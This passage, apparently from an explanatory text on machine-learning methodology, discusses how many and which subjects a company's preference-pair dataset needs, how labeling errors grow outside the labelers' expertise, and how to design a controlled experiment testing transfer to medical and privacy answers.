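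For medical claims, twelve subjects look more promising than three. In the earlier variance calculation, spreading 600 pairs over twelve subjects helped more than collecting ten times as many from three. The code-only result also suggests that more subjects would help, since more than 55,000 pairs brought no average benefit outside coding. Fifty pairs per subject is not far below the 64 examples per task at which Wang and colleagues saw returns flatten, though their model learned from hundreds of tasks. Twelve subjects may still be too few to make one general rule easier for the model to learn than twelve subject-specific ones.

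The choice of subjects matters as much as their number. Answers from twelve branches of engineering would share habits, such as asking for a log. A better set might include accounting, history, cooking and local news, with some prompts that need a short verdict and others where the firm answer is right. To cover privacy advice, the set would also need preference pairs in which people's interests conflict.

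Adding domains could also make the marks less accurate. The company's engineers might mark 5% of pairs wrongly in their own subjects and 25% in unfamiliar ones. If each wrong mark cancels a right one, 600 pairs would leave a net 540 right marks in the engineers' own subjects but only 300 in unfamiliar ones. Experts in the new fields would cost more, but they might be worth more than the extra 5,400 technical pairs.

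To find out which expansion works, the company would need a fourth dataset of 6,000 pairs in twelve subjects. Comparing all four would show the effect of adding subjects at each dataset size, and of adding pairs at each number of subjects. The twelve subjects would have to exclude medicine and privacy, or the test would no longer measure transfer. Training should also use the same number of updates for every dataset, for instance by going through the small ones ten times and the large ones once, with a check on whether the repetition itself did harm. Each version would need several training runs, since Aggarwal's scores varied widely from run to run. The company would also need to try several sets of twelve subjects, because one lucky choice, such as a subject that resembles medicine, could look like a benefit of breadth.
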